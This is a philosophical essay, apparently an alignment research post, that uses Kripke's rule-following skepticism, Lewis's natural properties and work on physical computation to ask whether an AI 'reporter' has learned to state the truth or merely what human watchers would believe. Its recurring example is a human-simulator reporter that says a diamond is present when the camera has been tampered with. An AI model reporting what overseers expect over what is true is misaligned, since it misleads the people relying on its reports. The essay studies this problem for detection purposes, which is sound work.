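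The stability condition also has a gap. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, imagines a rule that requires quus on prime-numbered attempts and addition on all others. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, making up 16.8% of the first thousand attempts and about 7.8% of the first million. So if somebody always gives the sum, the proportion of her answers that break this rule falls toward zero, and the condition doesn't exclude the rule.

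Stability is even less useful for a network. A person who checks her work may catch a slip, but a reporter whose computation involves no randomness gives the same output each time it receives the same scene, so all 20 of its doubtful answers are stable.

Normal situations are also hard to define. One natural definition is that the hardware is working, which would let the developers set aside outputs caused by a faulty chip. But the reporter gave the 20 answers on working hardware, so this definition wouldn't exclude them. Warren explains normality by history. According to Berg, he appeals to the situations in which a person's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, so oxygen, for example, doesn't count as interfering with her thinking. For a network, the closest equivalent is training. Normal situations would then be scenes like those it trained on, which people can mostly judge correctly.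 The direct translator and the human simulator agree in those scenes, except where the labelers made mistakes, and there the reporter's training favors what people believe. A tampered scene isn't normal in this sense, so the reporter's answer there, which would distinguish the two, doesn't count. On this definition, Warren's account either doesn't decide between them or slightly favors the human simulator.

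The developers could instead count a situation as normal only if nobody has tampered with the camera. But the same problem arises, because the two reporters hardly differ without tampering. Or the developers could define normal situations as those in which the reporter tells the truth, but then they would be assuming the rule they wanted to find.

Warren concedes that some errors may get past his conditions. Berg thinks this concession defeats his account, because the task was to identify errors, not just reduce their number. If a few of the answers that meet all the conditions are still mistakes, they must be mistakes by some standard other than the dispositions. Berg's example is a man who calls both elms and beeches "elms", though he agrees that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. He is sober and the light is good, so Warren's account implies that by "elm" he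 means "elm or beech" and that he is never wrong. By the same reasoning, if a reporter always outputs "yes" for a good replica, its "yes" would mean "diamond or good replica" and would be correct in all 1,000 scenes.

In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve (2020) requires less of the speaker. A disposition to give the sum of every pair of numbers has many exceptions, but a less demanding disposition, tied to certain inferences, might have none. A comparable requirement for a reporter might be that it never answers "yes" to both "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and "Is the diamond in the robber's pack?" But a human simulator would also meet this requirement, because the people it imitates don't believe the diamond is in both places.

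### Taking all the dispositions together

The man who confuses his trees has other dispositions, including his readiness to agree that elms aren't beeches. Kripke's target was a view that ties each word to one particular disposition, and Jackman thinks he overlooked theories that use all of a speaker's dispositions. On a holistic theory, what someone means is whatever best fits all of her usage and dispositions, with central beliefs counting for more than minor ones.

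This allows dispositions to be mistaken without any list of normal conditions. Jackman is disposed to call a distant, poorly lit raccoon a "cat". This is a mistake because it conflicts with more entrenched dispositions. He would call the animal a raccoon if he were closer and the light were better, and he denies that cats turn into raccoons when someone shines a light on them. Similarly, the disposition to answer 125 counts in favor of addition unless the skeptic can find something more entrenched that conflicts with it. Jackman doesn't believe there is any such thing. And if the skeptic did find enough conflicts, he would have shown that the woman surprisingly meant quus, not that there is no fact about what she meant.

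Holism is more useful for a reporter than a definition of normal conditions, since developers can ask the reporter many questions about the same scene. For one of the 20 scenes with a replica, they could ask whether the object on the pedestal is made of glass, whether it would scratch steel, and whether a jeweler would pay for it. They could also add footage from a second, closer camera. If the reporter then changes its "yes" to "no", that is a reason to treat the earlier "yes" as a mistake about a diamond, similar to the mistake in Jackman's raccoon example.

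But a human simulator would behave the same way. People change their minds when they get a closer look, and it would output what they then believed. It would also answer "yes" if asked whether a diamond can be missing although everyone believes it is there, because people know that this can happen. Its answers are as coherent as a sincere person's. So a holist who interprets the human simulator's outputs as claims should probably give its words their ordinary meanings. Its "yes" in the tampered scene would then be a false claim about the diamond.

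This verdict is reasonable, and it may even be the right account of what "yes" means there. But it applies equally to the human simulator and the direct translator. Both would be talking about diamonds in the ordinary sense, and they would differ in how often they are wrong. So a holist could settle what the reporter's words mean and still be unable to tell the owners which of the two they had.

Jackman's holism starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. Donald Davidson treated holding a sentence true as a state that may already involve meaning, while W. V. O. Quine tried to use only observable assent. A reporter prints "yes", which is at least something like assent in Quine's sense, but it is much less clear whether the reporter holds anything true.

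### What a reporter would say and what it should say

Kripke's main objection still stands. A disposition determines what the woman would answer, not what she *should* answer. She may fail to give the sum when she is tired, but her tiredness doesn't change what she should say.

How serious this is depends on how strong the "should" is. Guardo's argument requires only that she ought to answer 125 if she cares about getting the sum right. He points out that dispositionalists accept this. Boghossian also prefers a weak reading of the "should". In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he describes the "normativity" of meaning as a new label for the familiar fact that words have correct and incorrect uses. He asks that a theory let us read the correct use of a word off whatever gives the word its meaning.

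On the light reading, the normativity problem is largely the error problem again. We cannot tell whether 28 is correct from Smith's disposition to give that answer, or whether "yes" is correct from the reporter's disposition to output it for replicas. A dispositionalist who solved the error problem would also have met the normativity demand.

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit asks for something more substantial. For him, someone who follows a rule is guided by it and controls her answers so that they conform to it. An air-conditioning system controls a room's temperature in this sense, because it brings the temperature back down when hot air comes in. A person follows a rule just as robustly, but consciously and on purpose. Much of the time she can rely on habit, provided she is ready to notice when something has gone wrong. She might take a pepper for a tomato, for example,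 but she will think again when she bites into it.

A simple reporter doesn't correct its own outputs. It receives a scene, computes an output and stops. During training, gradient descent did the correcting by changing the weights whenever the outputs departed from the labels. If this resembles Pettit's air conditioner, then the setting on the dial was agreement with people's judgments, and the controller was the training procedure, which no longer runs once the reporter is in use. By Pettit's standard, neither a direct translator nor a human simulator follows a rule.

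That conclusion would matter to someone who wanted to praise or blame the reporter, but it matters far less to the vault's head of security, who has to decide whether to send a guard when the reporter outputs "yes". She needs to predict what the reporter will output when the pedestal is empty, and she can do that even if the reporter has no rule of its own.

One version of dispositionalism gives up the "should". *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts the skeptic's conclusion that nothing makes one use of a word correct and another incorrect, but denies that this would make communication impossible. It holds that a group of speakers needs dispositions that agree, and a speaker on her own needs dispositions that are stable. The owners of the vault could adopt this view, but they would have to decide whether the reporter should agree with the people watching the screen or with somebody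 who has opened the vault. They can choose agreement with somebody who has opened the vault for their own reasons, without first finding a fact about what the reporter means.

People use talk of mistakes to make predictions. If we say that Smith means addition and made a mistake with 19 + 19, we expect her to withdraw the 28 once somebody shows her how to carry. But this expectation is about another of her dispositions, and we could state it without the word "mistake", which is safer when we are describing a reporter. A developer who calls the 20 wrong answers "errors" may come to expect the reporter to aim at the truth and correct itself when it gets better information. A human simulator would meet this expectation whenever people could understand the better information, but would fail in the tampered scene, where they couldn't.

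So the head of security can do without the "should", but she still needs to know what the reporter would output in scenes unlike any that people have checked. To learn that, she would have to find out how the network produces its answers.

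## Whether the weights settle it

Developers can read every weight in a reporter, so they have a strong reply to the skeptic. They can say that the reporter's having these weights is the fact that settles which function it learned.

The weights determine the reporter's output for every possible input, or a definite probability for each output if outputs are chosen partly at random. Suppose the reporter takes in scenes as text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If the list has 50,000 tokens and every input is 100 tokens long, there are 50,000^100 possible inputs, or about 10^470, which is enormous but finite.

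Nobody will ever see the whole list of outputs. A computer that had checked a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. But the developers' argument requires only that the weights determine the list.

Readers of a blog post by the philosopher Edward Feser gave much the same reply about ordinary computers. The post, *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012), explains Kripke's view that nothing physical about a computer makes it an adding machine rather than a quadding one. One reader answered that anyone who understands a computer can inspect it and see what it will do with inputs it has never received. Another, a former programmer, wrote that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could work out from its logic gates whether it added or quadded.

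### A reporter with two weights

The reply works perfectly for a very small reporter. Let the reporter be a single unit that receives two signals from the predictor. The signal t is 1 if the predictor's state has the diamond present, and 0 if not. The signal s is 1 if the screen shows the diamond, and 0 if not. The unit multiplies each signal by a weight, and it prints "yes" when

> a_t · t + a_s · s > 0.5

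To keep the example small, suppose nobody tampers with anything during training, so t equals s in every training scene. The table gives four pairs of weights that fit this training.

| Weights (a_t, a_s) | Diamond there and on screen | Diamond gone and not on screen | Tampered scene (t = 0, s = 1) | Staged theft (t = 1, s = 0) | What the unit computes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Truth |
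| (0, 1) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Appearance |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | No | No | No | Truth and appearance together |
| (0.6, 0.6) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Either one |

The four units give the same answers in training, but anyone who can read the weights can tell them apart with a line of arithmetic. In the tampered scene, where the diamond is missing, their totals are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.6, and a unit prints "yes" only if its total is above 0.5. The last two units therefore give opposite answers, although their weights are close.

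Any other weights that fit the training must sum to more than 0.5, and they also compute one of these four functions. The unit computes truth if only a_t is above 0.5, appearance if only a_s is, "either one" if both are, and "both together" if neither is.

Where training starts and when it stops determine which of the four functions the developers get. Because t and s are equal in every training scene, changing either weight by the same amount has the same effect on the loss. Gradient descent, run on a smoothed version of the threshold, therefore always adds the same amount to both weights, and the gap between them never changes. Suppose they start at (0.3, −0.1). Training raises them to (0.46, 0.06), where the unit computes "both together", then to (0.7, 0.3), where it computes truth, and then to (1.0, 0.6), where it computes "either one". All its training answers are correct at each of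 these three points, so a developer watching only those answers would not see that the function had changed twice.

So for this reporter there is a plain fact about what it would print in a tampered scene, and the weights determine it.

### What the signal t stands for

The skeptic can point out that the example labels its signals. It defines t as 1 when the predictor's state "has the diamond present", but no number in a real network comes with such a label. Without the labels, the weights (1, 0) mean "copy the first signal" and the weights (0, 1) mean "copy the second". The truth unit and the appearance unit are the same device with its inputs swapped, so the difference between them depends entirely on what the two signals are.

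Part of this is an ordinary question about causes. The predictor's weights determine when t is on, and engineers can trace t back into the predictor to work out which scenes turn it on. They may find that t goes to 0 when a thief tapes a photo over the lens, but s does not. Finding such a signal in a large network is difficult, and researchers train small detectors called probes to look for one.

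The dispositional account's problem with error also arises inside the predictor. If t is also 1 when a good glass replica is on the pedestal, t might stand for "diamond", which makes that value incorrect, or for "diamond or good replica", which makes it correct.

The weights also contain no information about the vault's current state. Two vaults, one with a diamond and one with a perfect replica, could produce the same video after the same actions. A reporter whose output depends only on its input will give the same answer for both, and that answer will be true of only one. Strictly, then, no set of weights computes "report what is true" for every possible vault. Engineers could learn at most from the weights that the reporter passes on the predictor's picture of the scene. They would have to look inside some vaults to learn whether that picture is accurate.

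### Kripke on machines that break down

On pages 32 to 35 of his 1982 book, Kripke considers someone who says that he means addition because he is, or has built, a machine that embodies the addition function. Kripke answers that "machine" is ambiguous. It can refer to a program or to a concrete thing "made of metal and gears (or transistors and wires)", as Gandon (2019) reports in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*. A program is abstract, so it never jams, but something has to determine that this particular object is running that program. A concrete machine is finite and can jam.

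Kripke developed the argument in lectures in 1984, this time speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets it out from a transcript. The argument is against functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a program and the brain is the hardware running it.

Kripke begins with how a machine's size limits what it can compute. A machine with fixed storage can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it has to remember only the carry. It can't multiply numbers of every length, because the amount it has to remember grows with the numbers. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that equals multiplication for numbers below some N and gives zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. He asks what would make a machine or a person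 an implementation of multiplication rather than nultiplication.

An object malfunctions only relative to a program it is considered as running, so malfunctioning is not a physical property in the way that mass is. This is Kripke's answer to the natural reply that the machine *would* give the product if it never ran out of storage and never broke down, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the lecture. Feser gives the example of a machine with a stuck gear. Relative to some eccentric program, the stuck gear is working correctly, and a gear that turned freely would be faulty. Buechner (2011) describes the resulting circle in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. We have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to tell which events are breakdowns.

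People seldom notice the circle because they know who built their machines, and for what. Kripke asks his audience to imagine a machine that just fell from the sky. It has no designer whose intentions could settle what counts as a breakdown, and he thinks a brain is in the same position. According to Feser, Buechner adds that natural selection can't take the designer's place, because for any program it might have given us, another has equal survival value. Similarly, training can't take the designer's place for a reporter, because gradient descent selects networks for low loss, and in the vault example the human simulator's loss is as low as the direct translator's.

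### Whose intentions would count for a reporter

A reporter has an unusual relation to its designers. People designed the chips that run it, chose the layout of its units and wrote the training procedure, but nobody wrote its weights.

Suppose a faulty chip adds 0.01 to every total. The unit with weights (0.5, 0.5) now reaches 0.51 in the tampered scene and prints "yes". Someone could describe it as a broken "both together" unit or as a working "either one" unit. The engineers will call it broken, with good reason. They have the file of weights, they know what sum the chip's designers wanted it to compute, and they can run the same file on another machine and compare. Kripke can agree, because the engineers have appealed to the designers' intention and didn't need to know what the reporter means by "yes".

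Now suppose the hardware is perfect and the reporter is a human simulator. If the developers' intention decides which program the reporter is supposed to run, its "yes" in the tampered scene is a malfunction, because they were trying to make a direct translator. Like the ordinary meaning of "yes", their intention gives us a standard for judging the answer but doesn't let us predict it.

If only the chip designers' intentions count, the program is "multiply these numbers by these weights and add". The reporter runs that program correctly in every scene, so nothing it prints is a mistake. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* likewise describes a language model as always following one complex rule, which is to turn its input into a list of numbers and multiply the list by huge matrices many times. The model seems to follow a simple rule, such as addition, when the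 complex rule reduces to the simple one for certain inputs. For a reporter, the weights determine whether the complex rule reduces to "relay the predictor's picture" in tampered scenes.

Inspecting an ordinary computer can show that it computes a different function from the one people say it computes. Feser's readers pointed out that, at the level of basic instructions, every computer quadds, because there is a largest number it can handle. A 32-bit register that stores whole numbers from zero upward can hold at most 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to that returns it to 0. So the former programmer was right that the circuits would give a definite answer, but the answer would not be addition. People still say that the machine adds and that very large sums overflow, because they know what they want it for. Another reader mentioned his Texas Instruments calculator, which displays "Error" for results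 above about 10^99. It could be failing to add there, or correctly computing a function whose value is "Error" for large numbers.

Gandon warns against assuming that Wittgenstein, whose remarks Kripke took as his starting point, had computers in mind. Wittgenstein had trained as an engineer, and Gandon argues that he was thinking of mechanisms such as a crank and slider. In the science of machines founded on the work of the German engineer Franz Reuleaux, engineers derive the movement of every part from a drawing by assuming that the parts are perfectly rigid, so the drawing does not show them bending or melting. An engineer who calculates a reporter's output from its weights similarly assumes that the chips do exact arithmetic, or at least round as their specification says. This assumption is usually safe, and she can test it by running the file again, but the physical machine, unlike the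 drawing, can go wrong.

### Stabler's defense and Buechner's reply

Some philosophers think Kripke's machine argument fails even for functions like multiplication. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, reads Kripke as objecting that there is no noncircular way to hold that a physical system realizes any particular function with infinitely many inputs. He argues that the standard account of physical computation can answer this objection with a very minor and natural addition.

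Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, maintains that the problem is real and extends it from minds to physical computers in general. At each step where a machine could break down, the same behavior can count as normal operation for one function and a breakdown for another, so the number of candidate functions grows with the number of possible breakdowns. This growth wouldn't matter if users could simply stipulate which function their machine computes, but Buechner thinks it is hard to say which users would have that authority and what competence they would need. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) concludes more broadly that no physical thing can follow a logical or mathematical rule by virtue of its physical properties alone.

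The vault's owners don't have to wait for this dispute to end. Stabler's formulation concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, but their reporter has about 10^470 inputs, so they never need to say what it would print with unlimited storage. They do need to assume that tomorrow's hardware will work like today's. This is an ordinary engineering risk, which they can reduce by running the reporter on several machines and comparing the outputs.

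### A device that computes AND or OR

Even a machine that never breaks down may compute more than one function. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for an extreme version of this claim, that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. If that were true, the reply from weights would fail, because any reporter would implement both the direct translator and the human simulator. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that Putnam's proof fails and gave a stricter account of what implementing a computation requires. But a more modest claim survives Chalmers's restrictions.

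Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device with two input wires and one output wire. Its output voltage is high (7 to 10 volts) if both inputs are high, low (0 to 3 volts) if both are low, and medium (4 to 6 volts) otherwise. To read this as a logical operation, we have to sort the three ranges into two values. If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If medium also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is, so the device computes OR. Each sorting groups neighboring voltages together and respects how the device works, so neither is the kind of trick Putnam's critics complained about.

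Suppose an engineer builds a reporter from this device, with t on one wire and s on the other, and feeds it only high and low voltages.

| Scene | t | s | Output | Answer if only high counts as "yes" | Answer if medium also counts as "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond there and on screen | High | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone and not on screen | Low | Low | Low | No | No |
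| Tampered scene | Low | High | Medium | No | Yes |
| Staged theft | High | Low | Medium | No | Yes |

The device puts out about 5 volts in the tampered scene, and no study of the device alone will show whether that is a "yes". The owners can settle it by choosing an alarm to connect to the output. An alarm that sounds whenever the voltage is below 7 will sound in the tampered scene, while one that sounds only below 4 will stay silent. A reporter that prints words on a screen already has such a connection, because its designers decided which outputs become which words.

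Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact the connection supplies. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate connected to touch sensors on a mechanical arm. The gate's output is high unless both inputs are low. If a high voltage represents pressure, the gate signals pressure on the left side *or* the right. If a low voltage represents pressure, the same gate signals pressure on the left *and* the right. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the philosopher Frances Egan holds instead that the outside facts that matter are just causal facts about how voltages at the sensors affect the arm, and that talk of representation is a gloss on them. Egan's view suits the alarm, since the owners can trace the wires without deciding what any voltage means.

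In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate uncertainty about how to group physical states from uncertainty about what the grouped states stand for. The three-range device has the grouping problem, while the arm has the interpretation problem. A slide rule also has the interpretation problem, since it physically adds two lengths but multiplies two numbers because of how its scale is marked.

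Exchanging the meanings of 1 and 0 turns AND into OR, so it also turns the "both together" unit into the "either one" unit. But Fresco, Copeland and Wolf point out in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that the exchange leaves some functions unchanged. Their example is negation. Copying a signal is another, and since the truth unit and the appearance unit each copy a signal, the exchange can't turn a truth unit into an appearance unit. Only a mistake about which wire carries t could do that, and the engineers can check for that mistake by tracing the wires.

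Fresco and colleagues also insist that the record of a system's physical inputs and outputs is not up to the observer, because choosing such a record means proposing a scientific hypothesis, which can be false. The indeterminacy they describe arises afterward, when someone matches the voltages to logical or mathematical values. The head of security can rely on the physical record, as long as she knows which output makes the word "yes" appear on her screen.

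### Two networks with the same answers

Two reporters can also share every output and still work differently. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in 1981, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses. A machine now known as Blockhead behaves exactly like an intelligent adult, but it only looks up its replies in a gigantic store that researchers prepared in advance. Most philosophers deny that Blockhead is intelligent. If they are right, a complete list of inputs and outputs leaves out something about how a system works.

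No reporter could be a pure Blockhead, because its table would need 10^470 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A real network therefore has to use the same steps for huge numbers of inputs. But networks can still differ in less extreme ways. Researchers who worked out the algorithms used by small trained networks found that similar networks can learn different methods for the same arithmetic task.

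The two-weight reporter shows why the owners might care. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.3) both compute truth and give the same output in all four scenes. With (0.8, 0.3), the picture on the screen contributes to the total but never enough to change the answer. Suppose the developers train both units further on scenes without tampering, and each weight rises by 0.3. The pair (1, 0) becomes (1.3, 0.3), which still computes truth. The pair (0.8, 0.3) becomes (1.1, 0.6), which computes "either one", so it prints "yes" when the diamond is gone but the screen shows it in place. The two reporters had the same extension on the day of the audit, so only someone who had read the weights could have predicted that this training would spoil the second reporter but not the first.

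Knowing the algorithm also seems to help distinguish errors that are part of the learned function from faults. The reporter that outputs "no" in scenes with heavy glare, although the diamond is in plain view, could do so in two ways. In one version, a part of the network detects glare and reverses the answer. In another, bright light pushes a number past the largest value the chip can store, and this overflow makes the answer wrong. Most engineers would call the reversal part of the learned function and the overflow a fault. The two versions would also respond differently to repair, since chips that store larger numbers would fix the overflow but not the reversal.

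The skeptic can accept everything here except the word "fault". A program could include the overflow among its steps, just as "Error" could be the correct value of the calculator's function. Looking at the intermediate steps doesn't remove the problem of grouping either. Papayannopoulos and colleagues observe that algorithms are always at least as indeterminate as inputs and outputs, because more than one algorithm can produce the same outputs. Knowing the algorithm still helps the engineers predict what the reporter will do after retraining, on new chips, or with a larger input format.

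### What remains in dispute

Suppose the engineers have finished reading a reporter and its predictor and agree about every step. They can no longer disagree about whether the reporter will print "yes" in a given tampered scene, whether it switches to human belief in scenes with more than N objects, or whether its answer depends on a signal that goes off when someone covers the lens. These are the disagreements that could lead to the owners losing a diamond, and in each of them the two sides would expect the screen to show something different.

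The engineers could still disagree about whether t stands for diamonds alone or for both diamonds and good replicas, and about whether the outputs in glare are mistakes or correct values of an odd function. Both sides would expect the same behavior from the reporter.

In practice, nobody reads a large network so completely. An engineer who says that a reporter "passes on the predictor's picture" is summarizing billions of multiplications in a few words, and she has chosen those words over others that fit what she has examined just as well. "It passes on the predictor's picture, with a fault in glare" is shorter than a list of the scenes in which the reporter does or doesn't pass the picture on. Most people would prefer the shorter description and expect it to hold for the parts of the network she hasn't read. Both the preference and the expectation need a reason, because the weights are the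 same whichever description she writes down.

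## Whether simplicity or naturalness settles it

The engineer preferred a short description of her reporter. Most people reason similarly when they first hear about quus, concluding that the woman surely meant addition because addition is simpler. Simplicity could support such a conclusion in any of three ways.

- **Constitutive:** simplicity makes it the case that a system means one function. On this view, a reporter's rule is "report what is true" because that is the simplest rule that fits its answers.
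- **Evidential:** simplicity is a clue to a fact that something else makes true. An auditor who has seen a thousand answers bets on the simpler rule, and she could lose the bet.
- **Causal:** simplicity affects which network training produces. If gradient descent tends to find networks that compute simple functions, it will produce some reporters more often than others.

The auditor's bet is good only if something like the causal claim is true. If training tended to produce needlessly complicated reporters, a preference for simple hypotheses would mislead her. The constitutive claim doesn't depend on training, so it would apply equally to a reporter that came about by chance.

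### Kripke's objection to simplicity

Kripke mentions that simplicity is hard to define and that a Martian might find quus simpler than addition. His more basic objection is that simplicity can help people choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about. Suppose two theories about electrons fit every experiment. A physicist may prefer the simpler theory because she can't observe electrons directly. A being who could observe them would check directly which theory was true.

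The skeptic about meaning claims that no fact determines whether Kripke meant plus or quus. In a passage that Alexander Miller quotes in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, Kripke writes that not even "what an omniscient God would know" could establish which he meant. If so, simplicity can't be evidence of which function he meant, because there is no fact about it.

This objection doesn't apply to the question of what a reporter will print in a tampered scene, because the weights determine the answer and an omniscient being could read it off them. Developers who can't work this out from the weights are in the physicist's position, so they may use simplicity as evidence if they have reason to think that training favors simple functions. The objection does apply to the question of whether the "no" in glare is a mistake, because according to the skeptic even an omniscient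 being couldn't answer it.

The engineer could reply that her short description is only a convenient summary, and that she never claimed it was the one true account of what the reporter does. Kripke's argument then doesn't apply to her, because it is aimed at people who think statements about meaning describe facts. But she has also conceded most of the skeptic's position, which is that there is no fact about which function the reporter has learned.

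### Lewis on natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis held that simplicity determines which function a person means. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983), he starts from what someone with no philosophical training might say, which is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. On this view, nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to do something different, so she intends to add. Lewis thinks this solution is correct but requires a theory on which instances of adding really are all alike and instances of quadding are not.

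Lewis's theory is that some properties are more natural than others. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural, and other properties are natural to some degree. A common measure of naturalness is the length of a property's definition in terms of the fundamental properties of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, philosophers who use the term this way take naturalness to be objective, so the ranking would be the same "even if intelligent life had not existed at all". Addition and quus both fall between perfectly natural and perfectly unnatural, but quus is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an extra "or". Lewis concludes that quus is to that extent less eligible to be what somebody intends.

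He needs this ranking because he thinks behavior alone leaves the content of thoughts largely undetermined. In his simplified picture, we interpret a person by assigning a probability and a value to each way the world might be. The interpretation fits if the person always does what is best given those probabilities and values.

Suppose a guard is protecting a sealed display case that holds either a diamond or a replica so good that she could never tell the difference. On a sensible interpretation, she gives the diamond a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the replica a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. A perverse interpretation swaps the two pairs, so that she is 90% confident that the case holds a replica and cares only about replicas. On both interpretations, the expected value of the contents is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so both imply that she will guard the case equally carefully.

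To exclude perverse interpretations, Lewis adds principles of charity, which require the interpreter to assign beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the life of the person being interpreted. They include a presumption in favor of natural properties. For example, the interpreter should take people to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks.

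The presumption can fail. Lewis imagines someone who decides to tease philosophers by quadding from now on, and who therefore does intend to quadd. But quus needs something positive in its favor, such as this decision. The skeptic pointed out that nothing in the woman settles the matter for addition. Lewis answers that addition "can win by default" when nothing favors either function.

### Hybrids have an extra clause

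Most of the hybrid reporters share the defect that Lewis found in quus. The table sorts four rules by whether their definitions treat some cases differently from others and whether those definitions mention what people believe.

| Rule | Does the definition contain an "or" or an "otherwise"? | Does it mention human belief? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report what is true | No | No |
| Report what a human would believe | No | Yes |
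| Size hybrid: truth below N objects, human belief otherwise | Yes | Yes |
| Either-or hybrid: "yes" if the diamond is there or a human will believe it is | Yes | Yes |

If a reporter's outputs fit both truth and a size hybrid, Lewis's principle selects truth. It therefore rules out hybrids whose bound N is larger than any scene the reporter can receive, which the reporter's dispositions could not rule out. It also gives the engineer a reason, which she previously lacked, to call the outputs in glare mistakes, since "truth except in glare" adds an exception to "truth".

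But naturalness must be weighed against fit, and Lewis doesn't say how much each should count. Suppose the reporter prints "no" in 3,000 scenes with glare where the diamond is in plain view. The rule "truth" conflicts with all 3,000 outputs, while "truth except in glare" conflicts with none. Most people would still call these outputs mistakes. They would be less sure if the reporter answered falsely in half of all scenes, and Lewis's theory doesn't specify where the verdict should change.

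Naturalness also doesn't prevent a network from computing a hybrid function. The network that learned a quus-like function from short binary sums would have computed that function regardless of which one an interpreter said the network meant.

### Is truth more natural than predicted belief?

The human simulator's rule is no more disjunctive than the direct translator's, so Lewis's remark about disjunctions gives no reason to rank it lower. If the direct translator's rule is more eligible, the reason must be that the human simulator's rule also involves a human.

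This seems to be a good reason in the case of the diamond. Defining "a person would believe that the diamond is on the pedestal" requires saying what diamonds and pedestals are, and also what a person is, what believing is, and what the person has seen. A diamond is carbon in a certain crystal structure, but nobody knows how to define a human belief in terms of mass and charge, and the definition would surely be enormous. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz, 2006) gives a closely related example of how naturalness is supposed to work: being a tiger is more eligible than being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance.

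Lewis's default would then favor truth. A pollster may spend her career predicting what voters believe about crime. If she says "crime is rising", we still take her to be talking about crime, unless she indicates that she means the voters' opinion.

The case is weaker for a reporter that must answer every kind of question. "Report what is true" is short for something like "work out what people mean by the question, and answer it from the predictor's picture of the world". If an owner asks whether anyone has stolen the diamond, the answer depends on who owned it and who gave permission, which are facts about people. Even the word "diamond" refers to a crystal structure only because of how people use it. So a full definition of the direct translator mentions humans too.

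The direct translator might not have the shorter definition. A human simulator has to reproduce how a person would respond to the question and the video, which includes how the person understands the question. It doesn't need a separate dictionary from the predictor's variables to human words. If so, neither definition contains the other, and it is unclear which is longer.

Human belief isn't especially gerrymandered, either. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is easy to refer to because he has a sharp boundary and is part of many causal chains, and the same is true of the people who watch the vault.

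The training record might also count against truth, because only "what a human would believe" fits the 20 labels that people got wrong when good replicas misled them. An interpreter who chooses truth treats mentioning a human as a worse fault than 20 mismatches. Charity gives no clear answer. Lewis's version allows an interpreter to attribute errors to someone who has lived under deceptive conditions, so she could say that the replicas fooled the reporter's teachers and the reporter inherited their mistakes. But she could also compare the reporter to a clerk whose employers have only ever rewarded him for agreeing with them, and who might reasonably aim at agreement.

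So truth is the better candidate when the question is about a diamond, but nobody has a measure that would decide the matter for the general rule. Even a clear win for truth would be less useful than it sounds. It might mean that a human simulator's "yes" in the tampered scene is a false claim about a diamond, as the holist also concluded, but the owners would still get the same "yes". The default also might not apply to a human simulator, because its machinery for working out what a watcher would believe could be the kind of positive fact that, for Lewis, defeats the default.

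### Objections to naturalness

Boghossian (2015) asks where the notion of naturalness comes from. A defender of Lewis could define it as whatever makes people mean plus and not quus. Boghossian compares this to saying that something distinguishes knowledge from justified true belief and calling it "q", which would satisfy nobody.

The defender could instead borrow a notion of naturalness already used elsewhere, for example to explain which things are objectively similar or which regularities are laws of nature. But Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both natural properties of this kind and natural functions such as addition.

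This objection is less serious for the question about the diamond than for arithmetic. Diamonds resemble one another in structure, and laws of nature explain why they are hard, so the borrowed notion of naturalness applies to them directly. It is much harder to see how naturalness applies to "report what is true", understood as a function from every possible question and scene to an answer, so Boghossian's objection is as strong there as it was for plus.

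Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that even if Lewis's proposal picks out the right function, it can't meet Kripke's second condition, which concerns justification. The fact that a function is natural doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to conform to it. This isn't a problem for the vault's owners, because they supply their own standard.

The philosopher James Shaw objects that naturalness may also be remote from how people ordinarily decide what someone means. Suppose physicists discovered a fundamental property that diamonds share with good glass replicas, so that "diamond or good replica" turned out to be more natural than "diamond". Diamond owners wouldn't conclude that they had meant both all along, and if someone swapped their diamond for a replica, they would still want the diamond back.

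Chalmers finds the idea that natural properties attract reference interesting, but he sees little reason to accept radical versions of it, on which factors largely independent of a thinker's cognitive apparatus fix what she thinks about. A developer has a practical reason to share his caution, because a theory on which every reporter counts as having learned to report the truth, whatever its weights compute, would not help tell reporters apart.

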